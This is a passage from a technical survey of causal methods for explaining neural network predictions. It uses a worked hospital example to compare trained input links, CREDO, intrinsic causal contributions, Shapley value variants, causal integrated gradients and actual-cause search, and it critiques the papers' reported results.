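prediction error + λ × Σ (recorded value − value computed through the links)²

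where the sum runs over all records and all computed inputs. The second term is the reconstruction penalty, and λ sets its weight. Without it, the links could take on any values that happened to help the prediction.

In the hospital example, the graph has one link, from severity to treatment. The penalty is smallest when the link returns the average treatment at each severity, which is 0.2 + 0.6S. The first phase is necessary because, in the second, the computed treatment is an exact function of severity, so there is no overlap, and the formula 8 + 8T fits as well as 10 − 2T + 6S. Both give 9.6 days for mild patients and 14.4 for severe ones. The recorded treatments rule out 8 + 8T, which predicts 16 days for every treated patient.

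After training, the analyst sets severity to a value, lets the links update the treatment, and averages the output with the same Taylor formula that Chattopadhyay and colleagues used. One weakness is that the link returns a treatment value of 0.8 instead of treating 80% of patients. This can change the average if the output is a curved function of treatment, but not if it is linear.

The method also needs a stronger assumption than the 2019 method did. Reddy and colleagues allow causal links between inputs, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues ruled out, but they rule out hidden common causes, which the 2019 method allowed. Suppose doctors never looked at severity, and an unrecorded trait such as frailty made patients both severely ill and likely to be treated. The fitted link would still be 0.2 + 0.6S, and the method would give an indirect effect of −1.2 days when the true effect is zero.

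### How close the estimates came

Reddy and colleagues compared each method's estimates of total effects with reference values computed from a causal graph. The table gives the root mean square error, averaged over inputs. CREDO is a training method described below. The next section covers causal Shapley values, which are a way of dividing a single prediction among inputs.

| Data | Integrated gradients | ACE method of 2019 | Causal Shapley values | CREDO | Added links |
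|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Auto-MPG (fuel economy) | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Lung cancer | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Sachs (proteins) | 1.05 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 1.05 | 0.22 |

The added links have the lowest average error on all four datasets, though on lung cancer the lead of 0.02 is far smaller than the reported spread of 0.33. The synthetic data shows best where the gain comes from. Its equations are

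W = a random number between 0 and 1

Z = W/2 + noise

X = −W − Z + noise

Y = X³ + log(Z²) + noise

W affects the outcome only through Z and X. Removing the links doubled the error for W, from 0.04 to 0.08, but did not change the error for X, which affects no other input. This would be expected if the links capture how inputs affect one another.

The reference values describe effects on the outcome, not on the network's output, so a baseline can describe its network perfectly and still score badly. In the hospital example, an estimate of +6 for severity would count as an error of 1.2 days. Causal Shapley values are not meant to equal average causal effects, as the paper explains in an appendix.

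The tests on real data are weaker than they look. Reddy and colleagues list the last three datasets as real-world benchmarks, but Kancheti and colleagues, whose paper has two of the same authors, classify the lung cancer and protein data as synthetic data generated from known causal graphs. Auto-MPG describes 392 real cars, but its causal graph is unknown. The researchers drew one and asked the language model GPT-3.5 whether each arrow was correct. The score on this dataset therefore measures agreement with their graph, which gives an obvious advantage to a network trained on the same graph.

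An appendix reports a test of indirect effects alone, on the synthetic data. The average error is 1.67 with the added links and 1.72 for causal Shapley values, and on a second measure of error the links do slightly worse, 2.86 against 2.80. So the method is about level with its only competitor on indirect effects, which it was designed to capture. The errors are also strangely large. W has no direct effect, so its indirect and total effects are equal, yet the error is 3.09 for the indirect effect and 0.04 for the total. The two tables may use different scales. If they don't, the network must have learned a false direct effect that cancels the error in the indirect one.

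### Training a network to match known effects

Sometimes an expert knows roughly what an effect should look like. Kancheti and colleagues give the example of a network that predicts body mass index from data in which the people who eat most are fit runners. Such a network may learn that eating more lowers body mass index. Their method, CREDO, lets the expert specify that eating more should raise it, and trains the network to match.

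The expert supplies a shape for the effect, such as zero, rising or U-shaped, and a search over possible slopes or curves turns the shape into a function g. Training then minimizes

prediction error + λ × average of max(0, |slope of f − slope of g| − ε)

where the average runs over the training records, and ε is a small tolerance. Matching slopes has practical advantages over matching the effects themselves. Experts seldom know absolute values, slopes need no baseline, and computing them is cheap. On housing data, training took 40 seconds with the penalty and 36 without it.

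The penalty is stricter than the goal requires, because it applies to each record rather than to the average. Suppose treatment were a continuous dose with a slope of −1 for mild patients and −3 for severe ones. The average slope is −2, but with g set to −2 and no tolerance, CREDO would penalize the network by 1 on every record and push it towards a single slope for all patients.

For a total effect, CREDO uses the total derivative. This is the input's own slope plus, for each input it affects, that input's slope multiplied by how fast it responds. For severity, the total is 6 + (−2) × 0.6 = 4.8. The response rates come from separate regressions fitted to the data, but the analyst must already know which inputs severity affects. Kancheti and colleagues stress that this cannot be learned from the training data, since several causal graphs fit the same data. Where the graph is unknown, they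 constrain only direct effects.

In simulated data about grape yields, where potassium has no direct effect, CREDO reduced the error in the network's learned direct effect from 0.216 to 0.000, while accuracy fell from 82.95% to 82.60%. In data on criminal defendants, where the network predicts who will reoffend within two years, CREDO cut the direct effects of race to less than a third of their original size and lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. Race can still affect the predictions through other inputs, such as a defendant's record. Whether such an indirect effect is fair depends on which inputs it passes through. Kancheti and colleagues give the example of college admissions, where one might accept an effect of demographic background that passes through test scores but not a direct one.

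CREDO can impose false priors on a network almost as readily as true ones. On heart disease data, the network matched every slope tried for cholesterol. On medical spending data, accuracy was 86.0% under the prior assumed to be correct, that race has no effect, and imposing a slope of 2 lowered it only to 83.5%. In another test, where the true slope was 2, accuracy peaked there at 87.6% but stayed above 86% for every slope from 1 to 3. So when a network trained this way shows the effect an expert expected, it mostly confirms that the training worked and is very little evidence that the expert was right.

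### What an input adds to what it inherits

Direct and total effects both describe what happens when somebody changes an input. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2020) instead measures what each input adds to what it inherits from its causes. Suppose train A runs late and delays train B, which delays train C. Setting B's delay to zero would reduce C's delay, but B may only have been waiting for A. B's intrinsic contribution is the delay it adds to the delay it inherited from A.

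In another of their examples, the driver of a bank's money van could steal the cash, so intervening on the driver could have an enormous effect on the bank's revenue. But if drivers hardly ever steal, they explain almost none of the actual variation in revenue, so their intrinsic contribution is close to zero.

To compute it, one rewrites every variable in terms of the noise in the structural equations. In the hospital, severity is determined by the coin u, and treatment by u together with v, the random number that stands for doctors' habits. The output is then a function of u and v alone. Severity gets credit for the variation in the output that comes from u, and treatment for the variation that comes from v. Saha and colleagues, who brought the idea to neural networks, define the contribution of input j as

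Var(E[f | noise of j and of the inputs in I]) − Var(E[f | noise of the inputs in I])

where I is a set of inputs whose noise is already known. The variance of the hospital's predictions is 6.4. Knowing u splits the patients into groups with averages of 9.6 and 14.4, each 2.4 days from the overall mean, which accounts for 2.4² = 5.76. Severity therefore contributes 90% of the variance and treatment the remaining 0.64, or 10%.

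This calculation takes causes before effects. A second version averages over all orders, as Shapley values do, so it also includes what v explains when u is unknown. For the hospital, this gives 92% and 8%.

The second version depends on details that no data can determine. If doctors' habits towards mild patients were independent of their habits towards severe ones, the table of 1,000 patients would look the same, but treatment's share would be 7.5% instead of 8.1%. The difference can be much larger. Janzing and colleagues consider a message encrypted with a random secret key, so that the encrypted text looks like pure noise without the key. The message's contribution is half a bit of information per bit of text under equations that include the encryption, and zero under equations in which the text really is noise, though both fit the same data. The version that takes causes first avoids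 this problem because it needs only the observed variables and the graph.

Saha and colleagues motivate the measure with a network that predicts recovery time, and suggest that doctors could use it to look for treatments with intrinsic benefits. But the measure is a variance, so it doesn't distinguish benefit from harm. If the hospital's treatment added 2 days instead of removing them, its own contribution would still be 0.64. The contribution also depends on how doctors behave. If they treated every severe patient and no mild one, treatment would add no variation of its own and its contribution would be zero, even though its effect on the output would still be −2 days. Finally, the contribution depends on which causes the analyst has recorded, because the measure attributes to an input any variation it inherited from a cause missing from the graph.

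### Estimating the contribution with a generative model

The noise is unobserved, so Saha and colleagues train a causal normalizing flow, a generative model that turns random noise into realistic inputs one at a time, causes before effects. They assume that the causal graph is known, that there are no hidden common causes, and that the equations are smooth and can be run backwards. Under these conditions, any two flows that reproduce the data give the same contributions. The equation for a yes-or-no input such as treatment can't be run backwards, so they first add a random fraction to the input.

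To find how much of the variance comes from a given set of noise terms, the method draws two random sets of noise. It then makes a third by copying those terms from the second set and the rest from the first. The flow turns each set into inputs, and the network turns the inputs into predictions. If the second and third sets give similar predictions, the shared terms account for most of the variance.

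An appendix gives a shortcut for the version that takes causes first, which omits the flow and mixes recorded inputs instead of noise. Mixing recorded inputs appears to be a mistake, because it combines one patient's severity with another's treatment and so destroys the link between them. In the hospital example, the shortcut would attribute 84% of the variance to severity instead of 90%.

The experiments raise a related doubt. On the synthetic data with W, Z and X, both versions gave W a negligible contribution. Saha and colleagues find this reassuring because W affects the outcome only through the other two inputs, but that is a reason for W to have no *direct* effect. W causes most of the variation in X, much as train A caused B's delay. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, a rough calculation from the equations attributes about a quarter of the variance of X³ + log(Z²) to W.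 The shortcut in the appendix would return zero for W if the network's output doesn't depend directly on W, which could explain one of the two results but not the one that requires the flow.

Saha and colleagues also compared nine attribution methods by keeping the inputs each one ranked highest, setting the others to zero, and measuring how much the network's output changed, with a smaller change being better. On the synthetic data, eight methods tied. The intrinsic contributions beat the best competitor by 7% on Auto-MPG and by 6% on data about criminal defendants. But setting an input to zero doesn't change the other inputs, so a method can score well by finding inputs with large direct effects. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the method has separated an input's own contribution from what it inherits from the inputs that cause it.

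### Do these effects belong to the network?

Loftus and colleagues compute total effects without retraining the network. They attach the trained network to a separate causal model of the inputs by adding the prediction to the model's graph, drawing an arrow to it from every input the network uses, and using the network as the equation for the prediction. To find an input's total effect, they intervene on that input in the combined model, let the inputs it affects change accordingly, and record the predictions.

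Keeping the two parts separate shows what each contributes. The first section described two hospitals with the same network and the same table of patients. In the second hospital, a coin flip determines who is treated, and the treatment makes people ill. The hospitals differ only in the direction of the arrow between severity and treatment.

| Effect on the prediction | First hospital (S → T) | Second hospital (T → S) |
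|---|---|---|
| Treatment, direct | −2 | −2 |
| Treatment, total | −2 | +1.6 |
| Severity, direct | +6 | +6 |
| Severity, total | +4.8 | +6 |

The direct effects are the same in both columns, and anyone can check them by running the network. The total effects differ between the columns even though the network is the same, so they depend on both the network and the causal model.

Reddy and colleagues train the links between inputs as part of the network. The network learns the strength of each link, but the analyst chooses its direction, so the total effects depend partly on that choice. A link from treatment to severity, 0.2 + 0.6T, would reconstruct the hospital's records exactly as well as the link from severity to treatment. Retraining also produces a new network, whose direct effects may differ from those of the network to be explained.

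The combined answer is still right for many purposes. A hospital manager who expects sicker patients next winter should plan for predictions that rise by 4.8 days per additional severe case, because doctors will treat more patients. But if doctors start treating everyone, the correct figure becomes 6 days, while links trained on the old records will still give 4.8.

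## How should a single prediction be divided among inputs that depend on one another?

Average effects describe what an input does across all patients, but a doctor often wants to know about a single patient. The hospital's network predicts 14 days for a severely ill patient who received the treatment, 2 days more than the average prediction of 12. How much of that difference comes from severity, and how much from the treatment?

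Most attempts to answer this question use Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a payoff among the players of a cooperative game. Here the players are the inputs, and the payoff is the difference between this patient's prediction and the average prediction.

### The formula and what it leaves open

Suppose we start out knowing nothing about the patient, so that our best guess is 12 days. We then reveal the inputs one at a time and record how much each one changes the expected prediction. These changes usually depend on the order, so an input's Shapley value is its average change over all orders:

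φᵢ = Σ [|A|! × (n − |A| − 1)! / n!] × [v(A with i) − v(A)]

n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set A of inputs that excludes i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in A come before i, and v(A) is the expected prediction when only the inputs in A are known. With two inputs there are two orders, each with a weight of ½.

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes et al., 2020) lists four properties that only this formula satisfies together. The shares add up to the whole difference. An input that never changes v gets zero. Two inputs that always change v by the same amount get equal shares. If one network is a weighted sum of two others, its shares are the same weighted sum of their shares.

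None of this determines v. A network can't run without a number for every input, so computing v for a patient whose treatment is known but whose severity is not requires filling in the severity. When inputs depend on one another, different ways of filling it in give different shares.

### Four answers for one patient

Marginal filling draws the unrevealed inputs from the whole population, ignoring what has been revealed about the patient. Half of all patients are severe, so revealing the treatment gives v = 10 − 2 + 6 × 0.5 = 11. Half of them receive the treatment, so revealing severity gives v = 10 − 2 × 0.5 + 6 = 15. Revealing the treatment therefore lowers the expected prediction by 1 in either order, from 12 to 11 if it comes first and from 15 to 14 if it comes second. Its share is −1 and severity's is +3.

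Conditional filling draws the unrevealed inputs from patients who match this one on the revealed inputs. Among treated patients, 80% are severe, so revealing the treatment first gives a prediction of 12.8. Among severe patients, 80% are treated, so revealing severity first gives 14.4. Treatment now contributes +0.8 if it comes first and −0.4 if it comes second, an average of +0.2. Severity contributes an average of +1.8. The treatment appears to raise the prediction because, when it comes first, it gets credit for the severity that usually goes with it.

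Heskes and colleagues propose causal filling, which uses the distribution that the unrevealed inputs would have if someone set the revealed ones. Setting the treatment does not change how severe patients are, so v with only the treatment revealed is 11, as in marginal filling. Setting severity changes who gets treated, so v with only severity revealed is 14.4, as in conditional filling. The treatment's contributions are −1 and −0.4, which average to −0.7, and severity gets +2.7.

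Asymmetric Shapley values, which Frye and colleagues proposed in 2019, use only the orders in which causes come before their effects. At this hospital that means revealing severity first, which raises the expected prediction from 12 to 14.4. Revealing the treatment then lowers it to 14.

| Method | v, treatment known | v, severity known | Treatment's share | Severity's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
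| Marginal | 11 | 15 | −1 | +3 |
| Conditional | 12.8 | 14.4 | +0.2 | +1.8 |
| Causal | 11 | 14.4 | −0.7 | +2.7 |
| Asymmetric, severity first | not needed | 14.4 | −0.4 | +2.4 |

Each row adds up to +2, so the total gives no hint as to which row is right.

Causal values can also be split into direct and indirect parts, which applies the previous section's distinction between direct and total effects to a single prediction. Severity has a direct part of +3. Its indirect part is −0.6 when severity comes first, because severe patients are more likely to get the treatment, and zero when it comes second, because the treatment is already fixed. The indirect part therefore averages −0.3, and severity's total is +2.7. The treatment has only a direct part, since it affects no other input. Marginal values have no indirect parts.

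The last two rows depend on the causal graph. The second hospital from the first section, where treatment makes people ill, has the same table of patients and the same network, so the marginal and conditional shares don't change. But the causal shares become −0.1 for treatment and +2.1 for severity, and the asymmetric values, with treatment first, become +0.8 and +1.2.

### Do a network's inputs cause one another?

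Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal filling is the only correct choice because, as described in the first section, changing the number in one input slot doesn't change the other slots. The others therefore keep their usual joint distribution, which is what marginal filling uses.

They support this with the example of a network that returns its first input and ignores its second, on data where the two are always equal. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1 and the average output is ½. Conditional filling gives each input a share of ¼, so the ignored input gets half the credit. The rule that an irrelevant input gets zero still holds, because it applies only to inputs that don't change v, and under conditional filling the second input does change v. Marginal filling gives the inputs ½ and 0.

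The dispute affected SHAP, the popular software package that prompted the paper by Janzing and colleagues. SHAP's theory uses conditional filling, which is hard to compute, so its general-purpose version used marginal filling as an approximation. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal filling was right from the start and that the attempted improvements made it worse.

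Their experiments add little to the argument. They compared both kinds of Shapley value with a reference attribution in linear models, including models that predict one randomly chosen smartphone motion measurement from three others. The reference for each input was its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. Marginal values had much smaller errors, but in a linear model the marginal Shapley value equals this reference. The experiments therefore show that conditional values differ from marginal ones, which nobody disputes, but not which explain the prediction better.

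Heskes and colleagues accept that marginal values describe the algorithm correctly, but object that people asking for an explanation usually want to know about the features in the real world, where one feature can affect another. Marginal values would give zero to a genetic marker that affects the prediction only through other inputs, however strongly it influences them.

Their main example is a model that predicts bicycle rentals in Washington from the date and the weather. It predicted 6,117 rentals for 10 October 2012 and 6,241 for 3 December, and both days were about 13 °C. Marginal values attribute both predictions mostly to temperature and explain them in almost the same way, even though 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December. Causal values give credit to both season and temperature, so the explanations differ. Asymmetric values give most of the credit to the season.

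Heskes and colleagues justify this with norm theory, a psychological theory that people explain an event by contrasting it with what would have been normal. In the hospital example, the choice of filling changes what counts as normal. Receiving the treatment takes 1 day off the prediction when the patient is compared with all patients, half of whom are treated, but only 0.4 days when compared with severe patients, 80% of whom are treated. The causal share of −0.7 days is the average of the two.

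Psychological research doesn't settle which causal method to use, though. Heskes and colleagues cite one line of work in which people imagine several scenarios, which favours averaging over all orders. They also cite another in which people blame the earliest cause in a chain, which favours the asymmetric version. They did not test their own explanations on users and say that such studies are still needed.

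Each side seems right about its own question. An engineer who wants to know how the network responds to its treatment input should use −1. Someone who wants to know how the severity of a patient's illness led to the prediction, including through the doctors' decisions, also needs a causal graph.

### Why conditional values are not a compromise

Conditional filling accounts for the dependence between inputs without requiring a causal graph, but Heskes and colleagues show why leaving out the graph is a problem. They consider a network that ignores its first input, x₁, and returns a multiple of its second, x₂. Four different causal graphs can produce the same data. The table shows the credit x₁ gets under each graph, as a fraction of how much knowing x₁ changes the expected output.

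| Relation between the inputs | Marginal | Conditional | Causal | Asymmetric conditional | Asymmetric causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ causes x₂ | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ causes x₁ | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A hidden cause affects both | 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| Each affects the other | 0 | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Conditional values give x₁ the same credit in every row, even where changing it would affect neither x₂ nor the output. If x₁ is the temperature, x₂ the season and the output a hotel's occupancy, conditional values credit the temperature for an effect of the season. Frye and colleagues' original asymmetric values combine the restriction on orders with conditional filling, so they have the same error when there is a hidden common cause. Causal filling avoids it if the analyst knows that the common cause exists.

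Another weakness of asymmetric values is that they can change sharply when the analyst adds a causal link that has no effect. Take the two fair coins from the first section, where the output is 1 when exactly one shows heads. If the output is 1, each coin's share is ¼, half the difference between the output and its average of ½. If the analyst then declares that the first coin precedes the second but leaves them independent, the first coin's share drops to 0, because revealing it alone doesn't change the expected output, and the second coin's share rises to ½. Symmetric causal values stay at ¼ each. Heskes and colleagues therefore prefer the symmetric version unless there is a clear order in time.

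An analyst can use causal filling without a complete graph by sorting the inputs into ordered groups, such as date before weather, and stating for each group whether its members are correlated because of a common cause or because they influence one another. In the bicycle example, Heskes and colleagues treated the two seasonal variables as having a common cause and the weather variables as influencing one another. These assumptions are much easier to supply than a full graph, but the shares depend on them, and the data cannot confirm them.

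### Copies and impossible patients

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, object to both marginal and conditional values. Their complaint about conditional values is that the shares depend on which inputs the analyst chooses to list. Suppose the hospital's records contain a second column that repeats each patient's severity, and the network ignores it. Treatment now comes first in only a third of the orders. Its conditional share is

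⅓ × 0.8 + ⅔ × (−0.4) = 0

instead of +0.2, while severity and its copy get +1 each. The network's formula has not changed, and neither has any prediction. Kumar and colleagues warn that two fairness audits of the same network could reach different numbers because only one of them lists a feature that duplicates a sensitive one. Marginal values avoid this problem, since the copy gets zero and the other shares stay the same. So do causal values, as long as the copy has no influence on severity itself.

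An input may deserve credit even if the network ignores it. Suppose a lender's network uses postcodes and ignores race, but the two are closely related. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Adler and colleagues, who treat such indirect influence as something an audit should find. A non-zero conditional share for race would show that the lender's predictions vary with race, but not that the network uses race or that race caused anything, because any other feature correlated with the postcode would get credit in the same way.

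Marginal values require predictions for cases that cannot occur. Kumar and colleagues consider a network with three inputs, where the third is always the product of the first two. Marginal filling keeps the first two and draws the third from other records, so the third almost never equals their product. Such cases never appeared in training, so the network's outputs for them may be arbitrary.

The hospital that treats every severe patient and no mild one shows how much this can matter. Three formulas fit its data perfectly, and all predict 14 days for a severe, treated patient.

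| Formula | Marginal share, treatment | Marginal share, severity | Conditional share, each input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 − 2T + 6S | −1 | +3 | +1 |
| 10 + 4S | 0 | +2 | +1 |
| 10 + 4T | +2 | 0 | +1 |

The marginal shares differ only because the formulas give different predictions for treated mild patients and untreated severe ones, and this hospital has no patients of either kind. Kumar and colleagues regard such differences between formulas as irrelevant to explaining a real patient's prediction. Slack and colleagues, whom they cite, exploited this weakness by building models that discriminate on real cases but behave differently on the artificial cases SHAP generates, which makes the explanation look fair.

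One can reply that a network's behaviour in unfamiliar cases is a real property of the network. If the doctors start treating mild patients, the three formulas will give very different predictions, which can be seen in advance from the marginal shares but not from the conditional ones. The objection is stronger when the combination of inputs is impossible and not just absent from the data. For example, if one input is the product of two others, no change of policy will make it differ from that product.

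Causal filling does not fully avoid the problem either. When treatment is revealed first, it combines a treated patient with a severity drawn from the whole population, so half the time it runs this hospital's network on a treated mild patient. Revealing severity first avoids this, which is one reason to prefer asymmetric values.

### A share is not a prediction of what a change would do

However the missing inputs are filled in, a Shapley value compares the patient with an average, and is easily mistaken for the effect of changing an input. The marginal share of treatment is −1 day, but withholding treatment from this patient would raise the prediction by 2 days. If the hospital treated 90% of its patients, the marginal share would shrink to −0.2 days, while the effect of withholding treatment would still be 2 days. Janzing and colleagues defend this behaviour, arguing that an input close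 to its average does little to explain why the prediction is far from its own average. That is reasonable for explaining unusual predictions, but rerunning the network with the input changed is better for deciding what to change.

Kumar and colleagues give an example in which even the sign of an input's share is misleading. A model returns 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so its average output is 0. A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2, and x gets a share of +2. This person might conclude that raising x further would raise the output, but it would lower it, because the output is already at its maximum.

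Shares can also be uninformative when a network multiplies its inputs. If two independent inputs each average zero and the output is their product, then values of 1 and 100 give an output of 100 and shares of 50 each. The equal split has some justification, since replacing either value with its average would bring the output to zero. But the shares would be equal for any pair of values, so they add no information beyond the output.

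### Can the causal graph be learned from the data?

To compute causal or asymmetric Shapley values, an analyst must know how the inputs affect one another. In *Causal SHAP*, Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to learn this from the data with the PC algorithm. The algorithm starts by linking every pair of variables, then removes the link between any two that are independent, either outright or once some of the others are held fixed. Next, it works out the direction of some links. If A and B are both linked to C but not to each other, and C was not among the variables held fixed to make them independent, the arrows must run A → C ← B. A few further rules give directions to some of the remaining links.

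Some links often stay undirected. At the hospital, severity, treatment and actual recovery time are all associated, and holding any one fixed doesn't make the other two independent, so PC would keep all three links and orient none.

A second algorithm, IDA, considers the graphs that remain possible and uses regression to estimate the strength of each link. Causal SHAP multiplies the strengths along each path from an input to the outcome, then adds these products to get the input's total effect. It then computes causal Shapley values, multiplies each input's value by that input's share of the total effects, and rescales the results so that they add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction.

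The multiplication is hard to justify, because causal Shapley values already reflect how strongly each input affects the prediction. With the correct graph, weighting the hospital's shares by total effects of +4.8 for severity and −2 for treatment would change them from +2.7 and −0.7 to about +2.24 and −0.24. The new numbers no longer measure an average change in the expected prediction. They also depend on units unless the analyst standardizes the inputs, since recording a dose in grams instead of milligrams multiplies its slope by 1,000.

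More seriously, any input without a path to the outcome in the learned graph gets a share of zero, even if the model uses it. In one of the paper's tests, smoking and stress both increase coffee drinking and the risk of lung cancer, but coffee has no effect on that risk. Causal SHAP gives coffee a share of 0, while SHAP with marginal filling gives it 1.95. Marginal filling gives nothing to an input that the model ignores, so the 1.95 is good evidence that the model used coffee as a stand-in for smoking and stress. Ng and colleagues count the 0 as a success for their method, but someone using Causal SHAP to check the model for this kind of mistake would miss it.

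The reference values in this test were ordinary SHAP values for the same task without coffee, so they also describe a model that cannot use coffee. Causal SHAP came closest to them, with a reported root mean square error of 0.0167, compared with 1.64 for the next best method. These figures are sums of squared errors, and the correct root mean square errors are about 0.09 and 0.90. The ranking is unchanged.

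Real data have no reference values, so Ng and colleagues used an insertion test. They gave the model the inputs one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured how quickly the predictions became accurate. The score is the AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The table shows means and standard deviations over five runs.

| Method | Irritable bowel syndrome | Colorectal cancer |
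|---|---|---|
| Causal SHAP | 0.8594 ± 0.0227 | 0.6271 ± 0.0190 |
| Conditional values ("on manifold") | 0.8589 ± 0.0244 | 0.6243 ± 0.0132 |
| Marginal values (Kernel SHAP) | 0.8548 ± 0.0284 | 0.6263 ± 0.0149 |
| Asymmetric values | 0.8225 ± 0.0356 | 0.6177 ± 0.0170 |

Causal SHAP has the highest mean on both datasets, but its lead over the runner-up is 0.0005 on the first and 0.0008 on the second, a small fraction of the spread between runs. These results give no reason to prefer it to marginal or conditional values. Its lead over asymmetric values on the first dataset is larger, about one standard deviation. The test is also a poor measure of causal accuracy, because a ranking scores well if it puts informative inputs first, even when those inputs have no effect on the outcome.

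### Causal integrated gradients

Exact Shapley values quickly become impractical because the number of sets A doubles with each additional input, reaching about a million at twenty inputs. Programs sample a limited number of orders instead, but gene data with thousands of inputs are still too large for most versions that account for dependence. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method that needs less computation.

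Ordinary integrated gradients credits each input for its own movement along the line from the baseline to the actual case. The causal version follows the same line but divides the credit differently. When an input moves, the part of the movement that its causes predict goes to those causes, and the input keeps only the remainder. For an input i, the attribution is

Rᵢ = ∫ (slope of f in i) × (i's own movement) + Σⱼ ∫ (slope of f in j) × (response of j to i) × (movement of i)

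where the sum runs over the inputs j that i affects directly. The first part is the direct effect and the second the indirect one.

In the hospital example, the baseline is an average patient, with severity S = 0.5 and treatment T = 0.5. From this baseline to S = 1 and T = 1, both inputs increase by 0.5. Expected treatment is 0.2 + 0.6S, so the increase in severity predicts an increase of 0.3 in treatment. Severity does not predict the remaining 0.2.

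Severity: 6 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.3 = +2.4

Treatment: −2 × 0.2 = −0.4

These are the asymmetric Shapley values from the first table. Ordinary integrated gradients would credit treatment with the full 0.5 and return the marginal shares, −1 and +3. The causal version therefore favours early causes, as asymmetric values do. Michiels and colleagues acknowledge that it may give intermediate causes too little weight.

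The analyst must supply the graph, and a fitted model learns how each input responds to its causes. Michiels and colleagues generated artificial data with 100 to 1,000 inputs and compared each method's ranking of the inputs with the ranking by true causal effect. For inputs with no causes in the graph, the new method's ranking was almost perfect. Causal Shapley values were slightly less accurate, and ordinary integrated gradients were much less accurate. The new method also did best when they scored all inputs.

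The comparison puts causal Shapley values at a disadvantage on the largest datasets. With 464 or more inputs, the researchers saved time by cutting the Shapley sampling from 10 orders to 4 and from 50 background cases to 10, so some of the remaining error is sampling noise. The evaluation also scores only the inputs without causes, which favors a method that concentrates credit on them.

The gain in speed is clearer. Michiels and colleagues report reducing run times from hours to minutes. In the worst case, the computation required for both their method and sampled causal Shapley values grows with the square of the number of inputs, but if each input has few causes, their method requires computation only in proportion to that number. On real data with 6,941 genes, their method took 2.0 hours to explain 5,090 cells, plus 1.8 hours to fit the model of how genes affect one another. They considered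 causal Shapley values infeasible at that size.

A simulation of developing cells shows how much attributions depend on the graph. A small group of regulator genes drives the simulation, and methods are scored on how highly they rank these genes, from 0 for a random ranking to 100 for a perfect one. With the correct graph, causal integrated gradients scored 97.8. The researchers then damaged the part of the graph that contains the regulators.

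| Damage to the graph | 25% of links | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| False links added | 96.4 | 95.4 | 93.9 |
| Links removed | 93.3 | 89.5 | 70.4 |
| Links reversed | 78.6 | 61.8 | 50.7 |

False links in the graph do little harm, presumably because the fitted model gives them no effect. Reversed links do far more harm, and data alone often cannot determine a link's direction. A method with access to the graph might do well just by giving high ranks to genes near the top of the graph, whatever the network does. Michiels and colleagues tested for this in cells at six stages of development, which share one graph but have different active regulators. Their method ranked the right regulators highly in all six stages, while ordinary integrated gradients did so in none.

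Which method works better on real cells depends on whether one wants to find genes whose activity changes or the regulators behind those changes. The network's task was to recognize cells exposed to interferon, a protein involved in the immune response. Among the ten genes that ordinary integrated gradients ranked highest, 94–100% differed in activity between exposed and unexposed cells, depending on the cell type. The figure for the causal version was 34–52%. Michiels and colleagues explain that the causal version is designed to find regulators, which often change little themselves, and it did rank regulators known to respond to interferon higher than the other methods did. They also say that it is not meant for finding faults in a model. Like the other methods that use a graph, it can give credit to a gene that the network does not use.

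### Causes instead of shares

Some explanations don't divide the prediction at all. They list the smallest sets of inputs that, had they been different, would have changed it. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* does this with a definition of causation from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. A set of inputs is an actual cause of a result if it meets three conditions:

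1. The inputs have the stated values, and the result occurred.
2. Changing those inputs would have prevented the result, possibly with some other inputs held at their actual values.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

The second condition matters when changing one input also changes another. Suppose the hospital flags every prediction of 9 days or more, and our patient received the treatment only because the case was severe. If the case had been mild, the patient would have gone untreated and the prediction would have been 10 days, still high enough to be flagged. If we make the case mild but keep the treatment, the prediction falls to 8 days and is not flagged, so severity is a cause of the flag. Treatment is not a cause, because removing it raises the prediction to 16 days.

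A prediction can have several such causes. In the paper's example, a bank's network predicts a default risk of 0.66 for a loan applicant, where 0.5 or more counts as high. High expenses are a cause on their own, because changing them lowers the risk to 0.41. Negative cash flow is another, provided the applicant's unsecured exposure stays the same. Unlike a set of shares, a list of these causes shows the applicant that either change would have been enough.

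Finding every cause requires searching through combinations of inputs to change and inputs to hold fixed, and the number of combinations can roughly triple with each added input. The paper's algorithm speeds up the search by computing upper and lower bounds on the network's output for many combinations at once. If the bounds show that none of these combinations changes the result, it discards them all. It found all the causes within three minutes in every test with up to 28 inputs, whereas checking combinations one by one worked only up to 20 inputs. The algorithm requires a complete causal model and works only with yes-or-no inputs.

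The researchers also applied it to a network that selects households in the US food assistance programme for a review of possible payment errors. They took the causal links between the inputs from the programme's regulations. The median household had 23 causes. When they ignored the links, the median rose to 50, and 14.9% of the causes found were not causes under their causal model. Even 23 causes are a lot to explain to one household.

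## What can be learned when a common cause was never recorded?

Adjustment, weighting and causal Shapley values all need a record of the confounders. For a network that takes a handful of numbers, this record exists because only the inputs affect the output directly. The inputs to an image network are also fully recorded, but explanations in terms of pixels are not much use. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020) points out that changing one background pixel may have no effect on a prediction, while changing the whole background may alter it completely. People therefore prefer to explain image networks by concepts, such as fluid around the lungs or the shape of a bird's wing, but doing so brings back hidden confounding.

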